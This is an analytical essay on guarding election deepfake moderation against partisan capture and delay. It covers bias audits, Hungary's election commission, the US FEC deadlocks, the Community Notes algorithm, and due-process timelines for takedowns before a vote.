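Testers can check moderators for partisan bias by planting pairs of test items in their queue. The items in each pair differ only in the party concerned and use invented politicians, as *CivicBench* did. A different reviewer judges each item in a pair, since anyone who saw both would guess the purpose.

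Suppose testers do this with 400 pairs. Reviewers sanction both versions of 120 pairs and neither version of 200. In the other 80, they sanction only the party A version 50 times and only the party B version 30 times. Reviewers often disagree for reasons unrelated to party, but those disagreements should split about evenly, with 40 on each side. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about three times in a hundred, so it would be fair evidence of bias against party A.

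However, changing the party may also change how believable a post is. A fake clip of a politician promising to abolish a tax is more believable from some parties than from others, and a rule against deception has to take believability into account. People from both parties should check the pairs for such differences beforehand. The method also tests only how posts are judged, not how they reach the queue.

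In a blind re-review, auditors take a random sample of the body's real decisions, hide any sign of party, and have new reviewers judge the cases again. If the mistakes they find hurt one party more than the other, bias is a likely explanation. Hiding the party is easy with text but often impossible with a deepfake of a party leader. Foreign reviewers who don't recognise the politicians might help, but they would miss context that shows whether a clip is satire. Auditors could also recruit reviewers from each party and report their results separately. If even party A's reviewers think the body was harder on party B, party loyalty cannot explain the finding.

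The last row of the table suggests the most direct test, which is to compare the share of each party's innocent posts that the body sanctioned. Auditors would need about 1,050 innocent posts from each party to distinguish a 5 percent rate from an 8 percent rate with reasonable confidence. The sample has to include posts the body never reviewed.

Auditors can find where a bias arises by calculating this rate for both reported posts and all posts. In the example of the activists, the platform wrongly removed 5 percent of each party's reported innocent posts, so its reviewers were neutral. But it removed 0.5 percent of all innocent posts from one party and 2 percent from the other, because the complaints were skewed. Auditors should make the same comparison for missed violations, because a body can also favour a party by overlooking its fakes.

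### Hungary's election commission

The evidence of capture in Hungary comes mainly from ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), on the parliamentary election of 12 April. ODIHR is the election-observation office of the OSCE, an intergovernmental security organisation. Its observers attended all 19 meetings that the National Election Commission held while they were in the country.

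The commission had 15 permanent voting members. Parliament elected seven of them in 2022 for nine-year terms, by a two-thirds majority, and each of the eight parties with a parliamentary group appointed one. The seven elected members had to be law graduates without party affiliation. But the governing parties, Fidesz and KDNP, had enough seats to elect them alone, although the Jobbik party also voted for them. A 2022 amendment had taken the vote away from members whose parties had no parliamentary group, so the member from TISZA, the main opposition party, could speak but not vote.

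ODIHR observed that the seven elected members and the two appointed by Fidesz and KDNP regularly voted together, which gave them nine of the 15 votes. Only the commission's president could draft decisions, and the commission adopted the president's proposed outcome in every complaint and appeal, apart from isolated changes to sanctions.

Before election day, the commission handled 236 complaints and appeals and refused to consider half of them on formal grounds, such as a missing personal ID number. Complainants had no chance to correct even simple mistakes. In 48 cases about misuse of public office or resources, it dismissed the vast majority of complaints that alleged help for the ruling party and upheld the few that alleged help for the opposition.

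As the two-party example shows, that imbalance alone does not prove bias, since the complaints may have differed in quality. But a party that runs the ministries has far more opportunity to misuse public resources, so a neutral commission would probably have upheld more complaints against it. ODIHR also found that some decisions lacked sound and consistent reasoning. The Curia, Hungary's supreme court, overturned 13 of the 31 commission decisions it considered on their merits, or 42 percent. A reversal rate is not an error rate, but together with the voting pattern, this one is strong evidence of bias.

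The courts were only a partial remedy. The Hungarian Constitutional Court (2026) annulled an order of the Curia in a case about a Facebook video in which opposition mayor Péter Márki-Zay criticised Fidesz, its legislators and its voters ten days before the election.

Observers could see the bloc voting because they were in the room. The commission's minutes give only the overall result of each vote, and it does not stream its in-person meetings. If it published how each member voted, anyone could check for blocs with little effort.

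For AI-made content, the commission's bias may have mattered less than the lack of a responsible authority. Politicians circulated many AI videos, including one posted by the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video* describes an openly fictional scene in which the European Commission's president phones Péter Magyar, TISZA's leader, and gives him orders in Hungarian. ODIHR found that the law did not make clear who oversaw online campaigning, and that complaints about it led to no action. Inaction helps whichever party uses deceptive content most, but this doesn't prove that anyone intended that effect.

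TISZA won anyway, with 53.2 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute. In a separate analysis of disinformation, Political Capital (2026) concluded that Fidesz had used AI intensively without increasing its support. A captured commission evidently cannot guarantee an election victory, but we cannot tell from the result how many votes its decisions cost the opposition.

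The rule that failed now favours a different party, TISZA, which has more than the 133 seats needed to elect commission members alone. But the members elected in 2022 serve until 2031, so under the same rules TISZA could not replace its opponents' choices until then. Whoever holds two thirds of the seats that year could replace all seven at once.

### The US Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission's design would have prevented Hungary's problem. It has six members, at most three from any party, and needs four votes to take enforcement action, issue an advisory opinion or make a rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission* (2020). Neither party can use it against the other, but three members can block any of these actions. The commission enforces campaign finance law and has little power over what advertisements say, but it is the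 closest thing the United States has to a national authority on AI in campaign advertising.

In June 2023, the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on a petition from the advocacy group Public Citizen for rules on deepfake advertisements. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023) reports that Allen Dickerson, a Republican member, thought the commission could police only narrow kinds of fraud, such as one candidate's agent posing as another's. The Democratic chair, Dara Lindenbaum, also doubted the commission's power but wanted to hear public comments first, so the disagreement was smaller than the tied vote suggests.

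The commission asked for comments that August. According to Torchinsky and Roberts in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, it later voted 5–1 against writing new rules because the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation was "technology neutral" and already covered AI.

How often the FEC deadlocks depends on how one counts. Three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, in *Supplemental Responses*, to questions from a congressional committee, gave figures for cases that the commission considered after 1 April 2019 and had closed by May 2023:

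| What counts as a deadlocked case | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one split vote, among cases discussed in closed session | 289 of 451 | 64% |
| At least one split vote, adding cases settled without discussion | 289 of 619 | 47% |
| Every substantive vote split, among cases discussed in closed session | 64 of 451 | 14% |
| Every substantive vote split, adding cases settled without discussion | 64 of 619 | 10% |

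Cooksey and colleagues prefer the lower figures because members often propose motions they know will fail to put their position on record. That is reasonable, but the 64 percent figure shows how often the members initially disagreed. On the strictest count, the yearly share fell from 24 percent in 2019 to 5 percent in early 2023.

The Washington Times (2012) reported that ties made up 1 percent of the Federal Election Commission's 2,600 enforcement votes in the four years to 2007 and more than 13 percent of its 760 in the next four. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Is FEC deadlock good or not?*, puts the usual share below 5 percent of substantive votes and argues that the members mostly disagree about the law and are not protecting their parties.

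Tied votes can help one party more than the other even when no member votes in a party's interest. In the two-party example, a neutral body would leave 20 of party A's violations and 10 of party B's unpunished. If it also deadlocked on a random half of the violations it caught, those numbers would rise to 110 and 55. Party A would gain more because it committed more violations.

Since April 2025 the FEC has had too few members to vote on enforcement. The law requires four members for major business, and the commission fell below that number after President Trump fired a Democratic commissioner and two Republicans resigned. Another Republican left five months later. The two remaining members, both Democrats, can still oversee routine work, such as publishing finance reports.

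Greenwood (2026) reports in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* that the FEC's pending enforcement cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year. Roughly a third of the backlog is close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. In July 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House asked the commission for help with artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law*. The commission could not issue an advisory opinion in reply because it had fewer than four members.

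Trump nominated two Republicans to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in February 2026. A Senate committee approved them on party lines on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December and looked likely to confirm them (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Their confirmation would give the FEC two members from each party and restore its quorum, but every enforcement action would need all four votes, so any one member could block a case.

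It is unclear which party the shutdown helped. The commission cannot punish or clear anyone without a quorum, and Lee Goodman, a former Republican chair, told NOTUS that the lack of one might hurt conservatives more because they are more often the subject of complaints. In November, ten former Republican commissioners, including Dickerson, whose resignation ended the quorum, defended the bipartisan design but wrote that it "protects against partisan administration only when the Commission has a bipartisan quorum".

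### Rulings on truth in Ohio and South Australia

The FEC rarely has to decide whether a campaign statement is true, but Ohio's elections commission did, under a state law against knowingly or recklessly false statements about candidates. Its three Democratic and three Republican members chose a seventh from neither party, so the commission could avoid ties. However, anyone could file a complaint, and the commission had no good way to filter out tactical complaints from campaigns.

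In October 2010 Steve Driehaus, a Democratic congressman, filed a complaint with the Ohio Elections Commission against the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group. The group had said that his vote for President Obama's health care law was a vote for taxpayer-funded abortion. It had also planned a billboard saying so, but the billboard company refused to put it up after Driehaus's lawyer threatened legal action. Nineteen days before the election, a panel of the commission voted 2–1 that there was probable cause to proceed, which is not a finding that the statement was false. Driehaus lost his seat and withdrew the complaint, so the full commission never ruled.

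The group sued, and in 2014 the US Supreme Court let its challenge go ahead after hearing that the commission dealt with about 20 to 80 false-statement complaints a year. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2016, partly because a complainant could gain a campaign advantage without proving that a statement was false. The case is better evidence of selective complaints than of partisan commissioners. A balanced commission does not prevent that abuse, because the accused has to hire lawyers and answer questions during a campaign whatever the members decide.

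South Australia has had a law on misleading electoral advertising since 1985. It applies only to advertisements containing a purported statement of fact that is materially inaccurate and misleading, so it doesn't cover opinions. The state's electoral commissioner can ask advertisers to withdraw the material and publish a retraction, and the Supreme Court can order them to do so. The court upheld the law in 1995, in a case about a Labor advertisement on its opponents' schools policy.

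The law has survived under both Labor and Liberal governments, which is weak evidence that neither party regards its enforcement as captured. The governor appoints the commissioner on the recommendation of both houses of parliament. Having a single official avoids deadlock, but one poor appointment would be enough to capture the office. The commissioner also runs the elections, so a party that resents a ruling has a motive to attack the official who will oversee the count.

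South Australia's law could cover an AI-made video in an advertisement if the video misstated a fact. Unlike South Korea's ban on campaign deepfakes, it applies to ordinary lies and would probably allow an openly labelled fake that deceives nobody. The commissioner must also judge whether political claims are true, which invites more accusations of bias than deciding whether somebody used AI.

### Designs and their costs

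Every common protection against capture has a cost:

| Design | What it protects against | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal numbers from each party | One party using the body against the other | Ties, which leave violations unpunished |
| Supermajority votes | A narrow majority taking control | Blocked cases and empty seats |
| Non-party members | Open loyalty to a party | Somebody still has to choose them, and sympathies are hard to see |
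| Judges | Unexplained rulings and easy dismissal | Slower cases, and pressure to politicise judicial appointments |
| Random panels | Parties choosing who decides a case | Similar cases can end differently |
| Fixed terms and budgets | Threats to members' jobs or funding | A captured majority is also harder to remove |
| Agreement across camps in a crowd | Bias among a platform's staff | Most proposed corrections never appear |

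Hungary's supermajority rule failed because one coalition had enough seats to meet it alone. A safer rule would require a majority of the government's legislators and a majority of the opposition's. Either side could then block every appointment, so the rule would need a deadline after which, for example, a court chose from a shortlist. FEC members can stay on after their terms expire, which helps when the Senate is slow to confirm successors, but this did not help when members resigned or the president fired one.

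A body with equal numbers of members from each party needs a rule for ties. If a tie ends the case, the accused always benefits. US campaign finance law reduces this advantage by letting a complainant ask a court to review a dismissal or a failure to act, though a lawsuit will seldom finish before the election. Giving the chair a casting vote would break ties immediately, but whoever appointed the chair would then control the body.

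Capture is easier to detect when judges make the decisions and outsiders can read their reasons, as they can in Brazil. But a government that controls judicial appointments can capture a court too. ODIHR's criticism of Hungary covered how the adjudicating bodies as a whole, including the courts, handled disputes.

Random panels would weaken a bloc without removing it. If Hungary's commission had drawn three of its 15 voting members for each case, the nine-member bloc would have had a majority on 66 percent of panels, instead of winning every vote in the full commission. On a commission with three members from each of two parties, every three-person panel would have a majority from one party, decided by chance. This would remove ties, but a candidate could reasonably object to losing a case because of the draw.

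The draw would also make bias much easier to measure. Suppose 200 complaints against party A go to panels at random. Panels with a party A majority uphold 30 of their 100 complaints, and panels with a party B majority uphold 50 of theirs. Because the complaints were assigned at random, differences between the complaints themselves would rarely produce a gap that large. Auditors could therefore detect bias without knowing how many of the complaints were justified, but they could not tell whether one group of panels had been too lenient or the other too harsh.

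Fixed terms protect better against partisan capture when they end at different times. If Hungary's seven elected seats came up one by one over nine years, one would become vacant about every 15 months, and a parliament that sat for four years would fill about three. It could not choose a majority in one vote, as parliament did in 2022. A budget that the legislature sets for several years offers similar protection, but it may give the body less reason to correct slow or careless work.

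### Community Notes

Platforms can also take the decision away from appointed members. On X, users write Community Notes that add context to posts they think are misleading, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

The basic version of X's algorithm predicts how user u will rate note n as

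μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is the average rating and i_u is how generously the user tends to rate. The two f terms describe the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the algorithm infers from rating patterns, not party membership. Their product is large when the viewpoints match, so it accounts for support that comes merely from shared politics. The remaining term, i_n, measures the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint, and X publishes the note if i_n is high enough.

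If 90 raters come from one camp and 10 from the other, a note that everyone in the larger camp likes and everyone in the smaller camp rejects has 90 percent support. Leaving aside the algorithm's other adjustments, i_n reflects the midpoint between the two camps' levels of support, which is 50 percent. A note with 70 percent support in each camp has less support overall but a midpoint of 70 percent, so it would rank higher, and the larger camp cannot win simply by having more raters.

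*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) covers 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans wrote 60 percent of the posts that received proposed notes, but 70 percent of the posts with notes that reached "helpful" status (19,569 notes), so requiring agreement across camps widened the gap. Democrats posted more than Republicans in a separate random sample, so how much each party posts does not explain the result.

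This supports the earlier argument that a neutral system can sanction one party more, though Mosleh and Rand worked on both studies. It also means that replacing fact-checkers with a crowd does not produce equal numbers, though critics had treated unequal numbers as proof that the fact-checkers were biased. Cross-camp agreement is still not the same as truth, since both camps can share a mistake and one camp may reject a correct note about its own candidate.

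The main drawback is that about 91 percent of the proposed notes never reached helpful status. Many were probably bad. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts and only 13 passed, which could mean that opponents were writing notes out of hostility, that supporters were blocking valid ones, or both. A convincing deepfake of a candidate is likely to divide the camps when agreement matters most, and without agreement no note appears, much as a tied vote at the FEC blocks action. But a bad note does less damage than a wrongful removal, because the post stays up and readers can judge the note for themselves.

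An organised group could try to manipulate X's Community Notes by rating unrelated notes as the other side would, so that its members seemed to belong to both camps. The basic algorithm also places everyone on a single line between two viewpoints, which suits the United States better than countries with several large parties. Outsiders can at least look for these problems, because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code. Renault and colleagues used this public data for their study.

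## What process is owed when a decision must come before polling day?

Even a body that no party controls can decide too late. A deepfake can reach most of its audience within hours, and if a platform wrongly removes a candidate's genuine video, the candidate may not get it back until after the vote. Checks that protect candidates from wrongful removal also give real deceptions more time to spread.

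If the number of new viewers halves every 12 hours, a clip will have reached 16 percent of its eventual audience after three hours, 75 percent after a day and 87.5 percent after 36 hours. The 12-hour figure is an assumption, and old clips sometimes spread again. If a platform immediately removes a lawful video and interest in its subject fades at the same rate, restoring it a day later is too late for 75 percent of the people who would have watched.

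### The case for speed and the case for procedure

In February 2026 India gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove content on an authority's order, according to DW. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* says the same amendments explicitly brought deepfakes under India's platform rules and shortened the time for handling users' grievances.

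Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* defends the change by arguing that a 36-hour limit is "close to meaningless when the harm is front-loaded", because people have copied and reposted the content by then. In the model, a three-hour limit would keep the clip from most of its audience if it ran from posting, but it runs from when an authority notifies the platform. If officials take a day to notice the clip, it will have reached 79 percent of its audience when the new deadline expires, compared with 97 percent under the old one. In that case, faster detection would help more than an even shorter deadline.

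Newsreel Asia disagrees, arguing that a platform will remove doubtful posts quickly because it bears the legal risk of leaving them up, while the user may wait much longer to get a post back. A platform also cannot trace the source of every disputed video in three hours. In practice, the authority that sends the order makes the decision, so the user's protection depends on how carefully that authority works.

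### How much process is enough?

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) offers a way to decide how much procedure is owed. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. The Court ruled against him after weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how much extra procedure would reduce it, and the burden that the extra procedure would place on the public.

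One reason was that a later hearing could repair most of the damage, since Eldridge would receive all the missing payments if he won. No later ruling can give a candidate back the last five days of a campaign, so the argument for acting first and hearing people afterwards is much weaker for political posts. The test binds only American public bodies, but its three considerations are also relevant to decisions by Meta and foreign election commissions.

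The Court also treated reversal rates as relevant but not decisive. One side in *Eldridge* put the rate at 58.6 percent by dividing by appealed decisions, and the other put it at 3.3 percent by dividing by a much larger total.

For the four usual sanctions, the test supports roughly this much procedure:

| Sanction | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | A quick check, no hearing | Immediate notice and correction within hours |
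| Removal | A trained person traces the source and contacts the poster if time allows | Notice with the evidence, and a ruling on any appeal within a day |
| Account ban | A warning, a list of the posts at issue and a chance to answer | Appeal to people who took no part in the ban |
| Fine | A full hearing | Ordinary appeal, with repayment if it succeeds |

For labels, quick correction matters more than a hearing. A labelled post stays visible, and a platform could not hold a hearing for each of the millions of labels it applies. But a wrong label still implies to voters that an honest politician is lying, as Meta's mistaken label on a genuine photo of Donald Trump did.

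A removal silences a message, perhaps for the rest of the campaign. Tracing the source is the most valuable safeguard, and it need not take much staff time. In the run-up to the June 2026 elections, South Korea's election commission made about 123 deletion requests a day over deepfakes. A second check of ten minutes per request would take about 20 hours a day, or the work of three people. If each check took an hour, it would need 15 people, a small part of the commission's 440-person response team. The workload would be far larger for Meta, which would have to reserve such checks for political posts that are spreading quickly.

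An account ban also stops everything the user would have posted later. It often rests on several earlier decisions, and each one adds to the chance of error. If a platform bans users after five violations, and each finding has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 23 percent. The platform should therefore recheck all five before a ban, especially if the user never appealed the first four.

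In 2026, the Oversight Board reviewed Meta's decision to permanently disable an Instagram account that had posted severe threats of violence against a journalist. The threats made the ban easier to justify than most, but the Board still raised due process concerns about how Meta disables accounts and about its approach to accounts more broadly. These concerns matter beyond accounts that make threats. Meta also removed the "No Kings" movement's account before the US midterms, and in Europe it rarely gives Appeals Centre Europe the content the centre needs to review a suspension, so outsiders are least able to review Meta's harshest sanction.

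Fines can wait until after polling day, because an authority can repay money. About six months after the election, the Ulsan court fined the would-be candidate whose *TIME* honour was invented, and the delay did not harm his defence. The fine could bar him from office, which strengthens the case for a full hearing first.

### A video removed five days before the vote

Suppose a platform mistakes a candidate's genuine video for a deepfake and removes it five days before polling, and the candidate objects the same day. Two American cases involving requests for urgent relief indicate how fast courts can move, although neither was about restoring a removed post.

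Elon Musk's AI company xAI filed an emergency motion on 29 July 2026 against a Minnesota law on AI tools that make fake nude images. A judge denied it two days later, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), one factor against xAI was its delay in suing. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, waited 14 days in 2024 for an order against a California law on election deepfakes, by the dates his lawyers give in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

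| Route | Time taken | When the ruling would arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform appeal that somebody reads promptly | One day (assumed) | 4 days before the vote |
| Platform appeal that nobody reads, as with the Scottish video | No ruling | Never |
| Emergency order at the speed of the xAI case | 2 days | 3 days before the vote |
| Injunction at the speed of Kohls's California case | 14 days | 9 days after the vote |
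| Appeals Centre Europe, average case | 65 days | 60 days after the vote |
| Oversight Board, as with the Scottish video | About 10 months | Almost 10 months after the vote |

If a user appeals five days before the vote, only the platform's own appeal team or an emergency judge could help in time. Appeals Centre Europe waits up to 30 days for the platform to hand over the content, so even a default decision might come 25 days after the vote. The Oversight Board can expedite a case but rarely does, and users must exhaust Meta's appeals first.

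A candidate may not be able to turn to the emergency judge either. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private companies, so a candidate could use it to challenge an election authority's order but not Facebook's own decision.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court showed in May 2019 that a court can intervene against a platform before polling day. Four days before the European Parliament election, it ordered Facebook to restore the page of the far-right party Der III. Weg until the election was over. The court did not decide whether Facebook had been right to block the page. It compared the harm of wrongly refusing the order with the harm of wrongly granting it, and found that the party would suffer a serious and irreparable loss if it could not reach voters in the campaign's final days. But the order came months after Facebook had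 blocked the page, and after lower courts had refused the party's request.

The delays also leave deceptive content online. If South Korea's election commission requested the removal of an actual deepfake five days before the vote, then with average delays a domestic platform would delete it a day and a half before polling, and an overseas platform would delete it more than eight days after polling.

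### What courts have required

People can also challenge the rules before anyone applies them. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the case about Ohio's election commission, the US Supreme Court unanimously held that speakers who face a credible threat of prosecution can sue without waiting to be prosecuted. The Court counted the commission's proceedings as part of that threat, because a complaint can force its target to spend time and money on lawyers "in the crucial days leading up to an election". An appeals court struck the Ohio law down in 2016, partly because it did not guarantee a decision before the vote.

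California lost partly for a similar reason. Its law AB 2839 banned realistic fake media likely to harm a candidate, and allowed parody only with a disclaimer. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law in October 2024 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) and struck it down the following August in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). In the second ruling, he accepted that political deepfakes endanger elections and that the state had a compelling interest in regulating them, but found that the law was vague and restricted much more speech than necessary. It also let anyone who received a deceptive post sue, and Mendez cited *Driehaus* to warn that this invites malicious complaints.

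Mendez suggested narrower laws, such as one that covered only false statements about when and how to vote, or one that let only harmed candidates sue. He also thought the state had not shown that counter-speech would fail, although its expert said political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to X's Community Notes as a solution already in use, but X shows only a small minority of proposed notes to everyone, which weakens that evidence.

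A companion law, AB 2655, would have made platforms remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to elections. Mendez struck it down too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California has appealed, and the plaintiffs' March 2026 brief defends his ruling that Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, overrides AB 2655.

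Minnesota's ban, which is still in force, makes it a crime to knowingly share a realistic deepfake close to an election, without the consent of the person shown, in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A federal appeals court rejected a request to suspend it on 9 February 2026, in a ruling reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The judges held that Kohls could not sue because he labels his videos as parody and the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. Mary Franson, a state legislator, could sue because she had shared an unlabelled copy of Kohls's fake video of Kamala Harris. But she had waited 16 months without adequate explanation, so the court refused her urgent relief.

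The decision leaves labelled parody safe in Minnesota, but it did not settle whether the ban is constitutional. Kohls and Franson asked the full appeals court in March to rehear the case, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*. X's separate lawsuit has not settled the question either. On 2 December 2025 a judge ruled that X had no standing to argue that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law, according to FindLaw, but did not address X's free-speech claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X then amended its complaint, and the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has asked the judge to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

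Under these cases, American challengers lose if they sue before the law threatens them and may get no emergency order if they wait too long. Kohls got his California order within 14 days partly because he sued minutes after the governor signed the law.

Even the narrow laws that Mendez recommended may not survive a First Amendment challenge. Another Minnesota law bans knowingly false statements about voting that are made within 60 days of an election and intended to stop somebody from voting. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026), the Eighth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects a group's claim that felons still serving their sentences outside prison cannot vote, even if the claim is wrong. It disagreed with the lower court, which had refused to suspend the law. The case did not concern AI, and the dispute was partly about how to read the state constitution, so a fake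 recording that gives the wrong election date might be easier to ban. The Eighth Circuit heard the case in October 2025 and decided it ten months later, on 20 August 2026.

On 26 November 2026, South Korea's Constitutional Court also unanimously struck down a ban in the old election law on distributing documents for or against a candidate during the 180 days before an election. Kwak (2026), in *헌재 "'선거 180일전부터 문서 살포 금지' 舊선거법은 위헌"*, reports that the case began with a person charged with distributing material for Oh Se-hoon two days before the 2021 by-election for mayor of Seoul. The court found that the ban suppressed political speech for a long period even where the speech did not clearly harm the fairness of the election.

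That objection could apply to the deepfake ban in Article 82-8, which covers openly labelled videos that deceive nobody. But the deepfake ban is shorter and leaves people free to say the same thing without realistic AI media. The ruling also left the current 120-day version of the document ban in place. It is therefore only an encouraging sign for Open Net's challenge to Article 82-8. The ruling came more than five years after the by-election.

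India's courts have made more progress on notifying users than on deadlines. A High Court ruled in October that telling affected users about government removal orders is essential to natural justice, the principle that people should get a fair hearing, although the rules did not require it (Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026)). Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that the IT ministry had advised platforms to share these notices with users, including the alleged violation. The advice does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, so some users may still never learn who ordered their content blocked.

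Other Indian cases are still open. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) has asked the Delhi High Court to restore two Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings, and is contesting the rule that platforms must block content automatically. Manu Jain, an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing, is challenging the duty to use software to find and block content that earlier legal orders restricted. *Youth Congress leader moves Delhi HC against IT rules provision* (webindia123, 2026) reports that Jain accuses Meta of restricting posts related to the Congress politician Rahul Gandhi. *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (Benwal, 2026) reports that the court indefinitely adjourned the comedian's challenge to Sahyog, the government's portal for removal orders. The adjournment leaves Sahyog in place for the next election.

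### The protections, one by one

Users can't contest a decision they don't know about, so notice is the first requirement, and giving it takes almost no effort. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to send its statement of reasons no later than the moment the restriction takes effect. The Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards that civil society groups and academics published in 2018 and revised in 2021, also ask companies to say whether a government body prompted the removal. This information would be especially useful in South Korea, where a user has three days to file an objection with the election commission.

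A statement of reasons lets the user answer the specific accusation. Under Article 17, a platform must set out the facts it relied on and explain why the post breaks the rule. For a suspected deepfake, this should mean stating which part of the video the platform thinks is fake and what deception it would cause. A candidate who receives TikTok's catch-all "Misinformation" explanation doesn't learn which part is disputed or what the alleged deception is.

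Giving reasons and allowing appeals may not make people feel fairly treated. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several kinds of appeal in a large online experiment and found that none made an automated decision seem fairer to participants than offering no appeal. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and attributed each at random to contractors, algorithms, experts or juries of users. Users found experts more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who made it.

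Explanations may still change what people do. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* and found that users who got explanations for removals were less likely to have later posts removed. The study was observational, so the reason may be that moderators who explain removals run better communities. In politics, each side is likely to judge a ruling by whom it helps, so the number of wrong decisions an appeal system corrects is a better measure of it than how satisfied people are.

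If the case rests on a detector, the user should get the name of the tool, its score, the threshold and its error rates on similar material. Otherwise, a candidate with a retouched but genuine clip can't explain that the retouching probably caused the result. Disclosure also lets the other side find errors. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the state filed an expert's declaration on deepfakes, and Kohls's lawyers found that it cited an article that did not exist. The expert admitted that an AI tool had produced false citations, and the judge excluded the declaration. If a platform fears that publishing its thresholds would help people evade them, it could give them to the appellant's expert in confidence.

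Article 20 of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms from deciding complaints by software alone, but software may still make the first decision. In the last week of a campaign, the first decision is often the only one that matters. A person should check any removal of a political video before it takes effect, unless the post is an exact copy, including the caption, of one that a person has already judged.

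The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants the post removed, and more severe sanctions should require stronger proof. Suppose a wrongful removal does three times as much damage as a missed violation. Removal then does more good than harm only if the chance of a violation exceeds 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent. Suppose also that a label prevents half the damage of a real violation, and a wrong label does a fifth as much damage as a missed violation. Labeling is then better than doing nothing if the chance of a violation exceeds 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29 percent, and removal is better than labeling only if it exceeds 85 percent.

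These weights are invented, and people will disagree about them, but they show why a flag from software is weak grounds for removal. Where 5 percent of posts break the rule, even a very good detector may be right about only 49 percent of the posts it flags. On these assumptions, a flag alone would justify a label but not removal. If only 1 percent of posts break the rule, a flag alone would justify neither.

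A rule that the investigator and the judge must be separate is harder to insist on. South Korea's election commission finds the posts, requests their deletion and hears the objections. The US Supreme Court held in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) that combining such roles does not in itself violate due process, and a small authority may have no choice. South Korea's commission could still send each objection to a regional commission that wasn't involved in the original decision, whose staff would have less reason to defend it.

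A fast appeal would shorten the timeline most. Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely manner but sets no deadline in days. The revised Santa Clara Principles suggest faster appeals for time-sensitive content, such as political posts during an election. In the two weeks before polling day, a platform could promise to rule within 24 hours on appeals over posts about a candidate or the vote. It should base priority on the subject of the post, because faster appeals for candidates alone would leave out the citizens who criticise them. Campaigns would probably file a large number of appeals, so the platform could dismiss repeat appeals that add no evidence.

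Brazil's timetable allows judges, at least on paper, to rule before polling day. A case filed five days before the vote should end about two days before it, leaving time for an appeal.

Any order made without hearing the other side should expire automatically. US federal rules normally limit such orders to 14 days, far too long for a video removed five days before polling. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court, bear the burden of proof and keep any restraint in the meantime brief. An election version might give the authority 48 hours to prove its case, after which the post would be restored. But a deepfake could then reappear the day before the vote because an official missed a deadline. The platform could label the restored post as still under dispute.

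After the vote, remedies can do little to repair the damage and mainly discourage further abuse. A platform can restore a genuine video, tell the people who saw a false label that it was wrong, and keep the post and the file for auditors. An authority can fine somebody who knowingly reported a genuine video as fake, and a court can award damages.

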